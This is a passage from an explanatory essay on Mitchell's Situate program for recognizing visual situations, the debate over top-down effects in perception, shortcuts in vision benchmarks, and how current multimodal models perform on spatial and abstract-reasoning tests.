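Detections in the 2017 version's Workspace compete much as Copycat's structures do. The second walker displaced the first because it had more support, just as the group ss displaced a single s in Copycat's letter puzzle. Like Copycat's codelets, the agents post follow-up agents when results are promising, and weak lines of search end early.

The program allocates its effort more crudely than Copycat. Copycat's codelets have urgencies, so a promising line of work tends to move faster. The 2017 paper describes a plain random choice from the pool, so a promising proposal gains only a chance to be refined. The draft used unequal odds, but it made refiners less likely to run than the agents that had created them, so that they would not crowd out new proposals.

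Quinn and colleagues recognized that without Copycat's temperature, the program could spend too long on a poor interpretation, such as a wrong walker. The proposers' 50% chance of ignoring the location distribution was a substitute, but it stayed the same however well the search was going. With a temperature, the misled search would probably have become more random as it kept failing to find a dog, and a successful search would have become more focused.

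### Limits of the test

The results cover one situation and 100 positive test photographs. With a sample of that size, a recall near 0.5 has a standard error of about five percentage points from the choice of photographs alone. That error is much smaller than Situate's 27-point lead over Faster-RCNN at N = 10, but it makes the smaller gaps uncertain.

The positives were the group's own photographs and the negatives came from Visual Genome, so differences in scenery or framing could also have helped a program tell the sets apart without recognizing dog-walking. All four methods learned from the same Portland photographs, so this would probably have raised all their scores rather than favouring Situate. The Stanford results further reduce this concern, although they come from the earlier version.

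A photograph with no dog in it should be much easier to reject than one of a person playing with a dog in a park. Quinn and colleagues reported only combined results for the 400 negatives, which don't show how well Situate handled the difficult ones, where the arrangement of the objects matters most.

The group also predicted that active search would need significantly fewer proposals than other methods, which had been the main finding in 2016, but this time they reported no proposal counts. Situate ran at most 300 agents on a photograph, while IRSG considered 900 boxes. However, Situate also needed Faster-RCNN to process the whole photograph first, so the comparison does not show that Situate needed less computation.

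## Does seeing need concepts? Mitchell's argument and the evidence

Mitchell built Situate on a view of perception that goes back to Copycat. She thinks a viewer recognizes a situation by fitting a flexible concept to it, so the concept has to guide perception as it happens. On this view, it is a mistake for a program to list the objects in a photograph before working out what situation they form.

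### Why the concept has to come in early

Mitchell's argument starts from analogy. In her 2021 survey, she notes that people use the word "bridge" for a structure over a river, a passage in a song and an effort to close the gap between men and women, though these look nothing alike. She argues that people stretch a concept this far by mapping the new case onto one they already understand, and that they do the same, less noticeably, when they recognize a picture of a ski race or a protest march.

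Mitchell explained the role of feedback on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in an episode titled *Melanie Mitchell* about her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She described a concept as a kind of simulation in the head that produces expectations and guides where the viewer looks. Perception then combines information from the world with the viewer's own model of it. Her example was someone walking a cat. Because the concepts of cat and dog are connected, an onlooker immediately sees the likeness to dog-walking, and the differences help them predict what will happen.

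She contrasted this with the neural networks of the time, which applied the same filters to every part of an image and had no feedback to mark which parts were important and which irrelevant. She thought deep learning was a good approach to some aspects of perception, but that perception involved a lot more.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, had made the stronger claim that perception is inseparable from other cognitive processes "even in principle". If so, researchers cannot justify starting a program from hand-written descriptions by assuming that a separate module will someday supply them. *Analogy Just Looks Like* (1998), a reply from the structure-mapping side, defends dividing analogy into steps such as retrieving a similar case, mapping it and abstracting what the two cases share.

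The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because separate components can exchange information repeatedly. In Situate, for example, the neural networks and the situation model are distinct parts, but each affects what the other does next throughout a run.

### What Situate's results bear on

Mitchell's argument combines the claims that feedback helps a search, that human vision relies on feedback, and that no system can understand images without it. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

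Situate's results are mainly about whether feedback helps a search. The 2016 experiments, which assumed perfect recognition, support the idea that it does. The 2017 retrieval test, in which the program had to judge its own guesses, supports it less clearly. Feedback can also hurt, as it did in the draft's example of a search that it misled.

The experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show how people see. On that question, Quinn and colleagues relied on earlier research, including a study in which the context of a scene guided people's eye movements. Few would dispute that expectations affect where people look, but researchers disagree about whether expectations also change visual processing itself. Newen and Vetter (2016) describe several positions. Zenon Pylyshyn held that a person's beliefs cannot affect an early stage of vision, and Athanassios Raftopoulos later limited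 that stage to roughly the first 100 milliseconds. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl went further, arguing that it is still plausible that cognition has no top-down effects on perception. In their view, cognition acts only before visual processing begins or after it has finished.

Situate would fit even this strict view. The situation model affects where the program places a box, and later how much support the box receives. Between those two steps, the neural network computes the same 4,096 features from the same box, whatever the situation model predicts there. So Situate's guidance is closer to moving the eyes than to seeing differently, and its success doesn't require the inseparability that Chalmers and colleagues argued for. *How to (and how not to) think about top-down influences on visual perception* takes a more moderate position on human vision, accepting top-down processing but finding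 clear constraints on it.

Mitchell has been more tentative about whether a system could do without such guidance. In an interview that Eric Normand published as *Pre-West Interview*, she said it would be "hard --- maybe impossible" for purely statistical methods to learn to recognize situations such as a dog show or taking a dog for a walk. Her reasons were that the objects have to be related in specific ways and that many instances depart from the prototype. She proposed using a network of concepts like Copycat's, and described her work on visual situations as an attempt to connect such a network to deep networks.

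Situate could not have settled this question, because one program's success with guidance does not show that every program without it must fail. Situate also never attempted the flexible part of the task, since no published version performed a conceptual slippage or made an analogy. Its situation model covered bounding boxes but not actions such as walking.

### A rival that ignored relationships

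In the 2017 test, IRSG did no better than Faster-RCNN alone, although it was supposed to use the relationships between objects. To find out why, Conser and colleagues went back to the 5,000 photographs that IRSG's designers had used in their own tests, 4,000 of them for training. A typical query was "standing man wearing shirt", which has two objects, a relationship and an attribute. The designers had reported that the full system did slightly better than a version without relationships.

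Conser and colleagues compared IRSG with a much simpler method that ignored attributes and relationships. For each object in the query, it took the box that IRSG's own network rated most likely to contain that object, then combined the ratings with a geometric mean. On 150 queries, the two methods had nearly identical recall, from the top-ranked image to the top 1,000. The small difference from the original result may be due to a slightly different measure of recall or to different queries, since IRSG's designers had used 119 that they did not list.

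Part of the problem was IRSG's relationship models. A useful model should raise the scores of some images and lower those of others. Conser and colleagues plotted each image's score with relationships against its score without them. For the query "clear glasses on woman", the scores without relationships accounted for 97% of the variation in the full scores (r² = 0.97). More than 90% of the queries had an r² of at least 0.8, so the relationships added little.

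The photographs also made it less necessary to check relationships. If a picture contains one standing man and one shirt, a program can find the right pair without checking who is wearing what. In other pictures, every candidate is correct, as when the query is "black tire on road" and every tire in the scene is black and on the road. Conser and colleagues did not have time for an exact count, but their sampling suggested that such cases affected at least half of the queries. They also found near-duplicates, such as "bus on gray street" and "bus on gray road", and removing these left 105 distinct queries. The median query had only five correct images. Many objects had wrong labels or none, so a program could lose credit for a correct answer.

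The group then wrote seven cleaner queries, corrected the labels for the objects in them and made sure that each had at least ten correct test images. The queries were "person has beard", "person wearing helmet", "person wearing sunglasses", "pillow on couch", "person on skateboard", "person on bench" and "person on horse". On average, IRSG again did about as well on these queries as the method that ignored relationships.

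This is good evidence that the messy data had not masked a real advantage. But even the clean queries were not very demanding. When a photograph contains a person and a beard, the beard is almost always on the person, so checking the relationship can add little. "Person on horse" is a better test, because people also stand next to horses, but it had only 13 correct images.

Conser and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related task, which uses the same photographs with 4,710 queries. Given "horse following person", for example, a program has to find the particular horse and person that fit the description. The group retrained Faster-RCNN on the object categories and took its most confident box for each one. They checked the boxes by eye and found both correct in 56% of cases, although the detector had used no information about relationships. They argued that results on this dataset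 mean little without such a baseline. They had not yet rerun the relationship-based method, so the study does not show how much that method gained from relationships. The other 44% may include cases in which the detector missed an object.

The 2019 study supports Mitchell's suspicion of benchmark scores. Her 2021 survey gives another reason for it, using RAVEN, a large set of visual puzzles in which the solver picks one of eight answers to complete a pattern. RAVEN's designers made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, so the right answer combined the most common shape, shading and size among the eight. A network trained only on the answer choices, without the puzzles, scored about 90%. Mitchell concluded that accuracy alone can be misleading.

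The study also weakens one of Situate's results. Since IRSG was in effect ignoring relationships, Situate's lead over it is weak evidence of how Situate would have done against a program that used them well. The Portland photographs have some of the same bias. Each has only one dog and one leash, so the walker is the only object for which the program may have to choose between several real candidates.

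### Recognizing situations without a situation model

Other researchers were meanwhile training networks to recognize situations more directly. *Grounded Situation Recognition* (2020) introduced a task in which a program names the activity in a photograph, names the people and things involved, and draws boxes around them. In sample searches, given a picture of a baker kneading dough, this approach found pictures with the same meaning, while methods based on general appearance or lists of objects struggled. *Collaborative Transformers for Grounded Situation Recognition* (2022) applies a newer type of network to the task and compares photographs by their five most likely activities. These systems cover many activities with one model. They still need a list of roles for each verb, but not a separate model of where the objects usually lie.

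Today's large models, trained on images and text, do not need the list of roles either. They can describe a photograph of a cyclist holding a dog's leash without being told which objects to expect or how they will be arranged. They also do well on spatial relationships, which Situate had to learn separately for its one situation. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relative position, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

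The models did this without built-in geometric components, though *FlowBench* could not establish whether scale, data or something else was responsible. Spatial relationships are only part of a situation, but they were the part Situate modelled. Mitchell's "maybe impossible" now looks wrong for ordinary situations and many unusual ones, at least if it means a program needs a hand-built network of concepts. Current models may have learned a form of top-down guidance, so it is less clear that they work without it.

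### Attention and second looks

The likeliest place for such guidance is attention, a mechanism by which a network decides how much each piece of information should count. In a common design, one part of the model cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another part processes these together with the user's question and the words of the answer so far. In the basic version, the weight given to patch j is:

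weight of patch j = exp(q · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ sum of exp(q · kᵢ ÷ √d) over all patches i

Here q represents the information relevant at that point, kⱼ the information in patch j, and d is the length of these lists. Suppose there are only two patches, one showing a leash and one a tree, and q · k ÷ √d is 2 for the leash and 0 for the tree. The leash then gets a weight of 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88, and the tree gets 0.12. A question about the tree would produce a different q and could reverse the weights.

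On one reading, this is top-down influence, because the question and the partial answer determine which parts of the image matter, and each new word can change the weights. A model that has just written "a man on a bicycle is holding" may give more weight to the patch with the leash. The concepts are in learned parameters rather than a hand-built diagram, but they still affect how the model uses the image. Mitchell concedes part of this point in her 2021 survey, noting that deep networks, unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, do not separate building a description from mapping it.

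On a stricter reading, attention only selects from an existing description. In many models, the part that processes the image finishes before the question has any effect. If that part has blurred a thin leash into the background, changing the attention weights later will not recover the leash. Situate could return to the pixels and try another box, and it could replace the explicit interpretation in its Workspace with a better one.

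Some current models can also go back to the pixels, by cropping or enlarging part of an image while they reason. Quinn and colleagues defined active perception as a process in which the information acquired continually feeds back to control what happens next. A model meets that definition if it detects a dog, enlarges the area beside it to check for a leash and then revises its answer, but not if it enlarges every part of the image in a fixed order.

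Mitchell's recent work includes some indirect evidence on this. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 model received the puzzles as images, more reasoning effort did not improve its accuracy, which was 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium effort. When it could also write and run Python code, its accuracy rose from 18.1% at low effort to 29.2% at medium effort, and it used most of the extra effort to run more code.

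So more reasoning helped when the model could also do more with the image. This fits Mitchell's emphasis on active perception, but it does not show that concepts guided the process. The models often used computer vision libraries to compensate for errors such as misjudging the size of a grid. Much of the gain could therefore have come from a more accurate copy of the grid, which a program can make without any concept of what the puzzle is about.

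### Finding the concept but missing the answer

Beger and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether models solved the puzzles with the intended concepts. They asked each model to state its rule as well as draw the answer, and then classified the rules by hand. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but depended on code numbers that were meant to be arbitrary.

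With medium effort and access to Python, the results were:

| | Correct answers, puzzles as text | Correct answers, puzzles as images | Intended rule stated, puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, answered 73% correctly. Given the puzzles as text, o3 scored slightly higher, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The figure for people is less certain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind their correct answers. Given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right answer, so accuracy alone understated their grasp of the rules.

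These results complicate Mitchell's argument. In *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, a 2021 interview in Quanta Magazine, she doubted that systems such as GPT-3 would learn to abstract given enough data. She also said none of the systems she had discussed could handle ARC, the harder set of puzzles on which ConceptARC is based. By the time of the ConceptARC study, models had exceeded human performance on the original ARC, and in the study they often identified the intended concept.

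With images, a model could have the right concept and still fail to produce the right grid. Mitchell could take this as a sign that the concept was not feeding back into perception. A simpler explanation is that the models saw the grids too poorly for any concept to make up for it. The study does not show which explanation is right, and the models it tested are now well behind the best available. Beger and colleagues maintain that a good score is still distinct from the underlying ability in newer models, and that AI systems will need to grasp human abstractions to generalize and explain themselves in ways people understand.

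### What current models still get wrong

Newer models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on tasks that call for intuitive visual judgment. It attributes 53% of them to perception, 41% to inferring something that was not directly visible and only 5% to abstract reasoning. The two most common errors were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%), as Situate did when it picked the wrong person as the walker. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the models that failed did so for the same reason.

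A guided second look might correct a missed cue, but some errors may come from too much expectation rather than too little. In one example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), four leading models were asked where a person was looking. All four answered "toward the observer" on each of three attempts because the head faced forward, although the eyes were turned to the left. The study also describes "prior substitution", in which a model gives the usual answer instead of the one in the picture. More top-down influence could make such mistakes worse unless the model also checked its expectations against the image, as Situate did when it replaced the wrong walker.

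*HumanSightBench* also cautions that its tests do not isolate perception as the cause of a wrong answer, and that a model can answer correctly while pointing to the wrong part of the image. Counting perception errors therefore cannot show whether a model lacks guidance from concepts. A more direct test would compare the same model on the same photographs with and without the ability to choose where to look again. The 2016 experiments made a similar comparison between Situate and a version that never updated its expectations.
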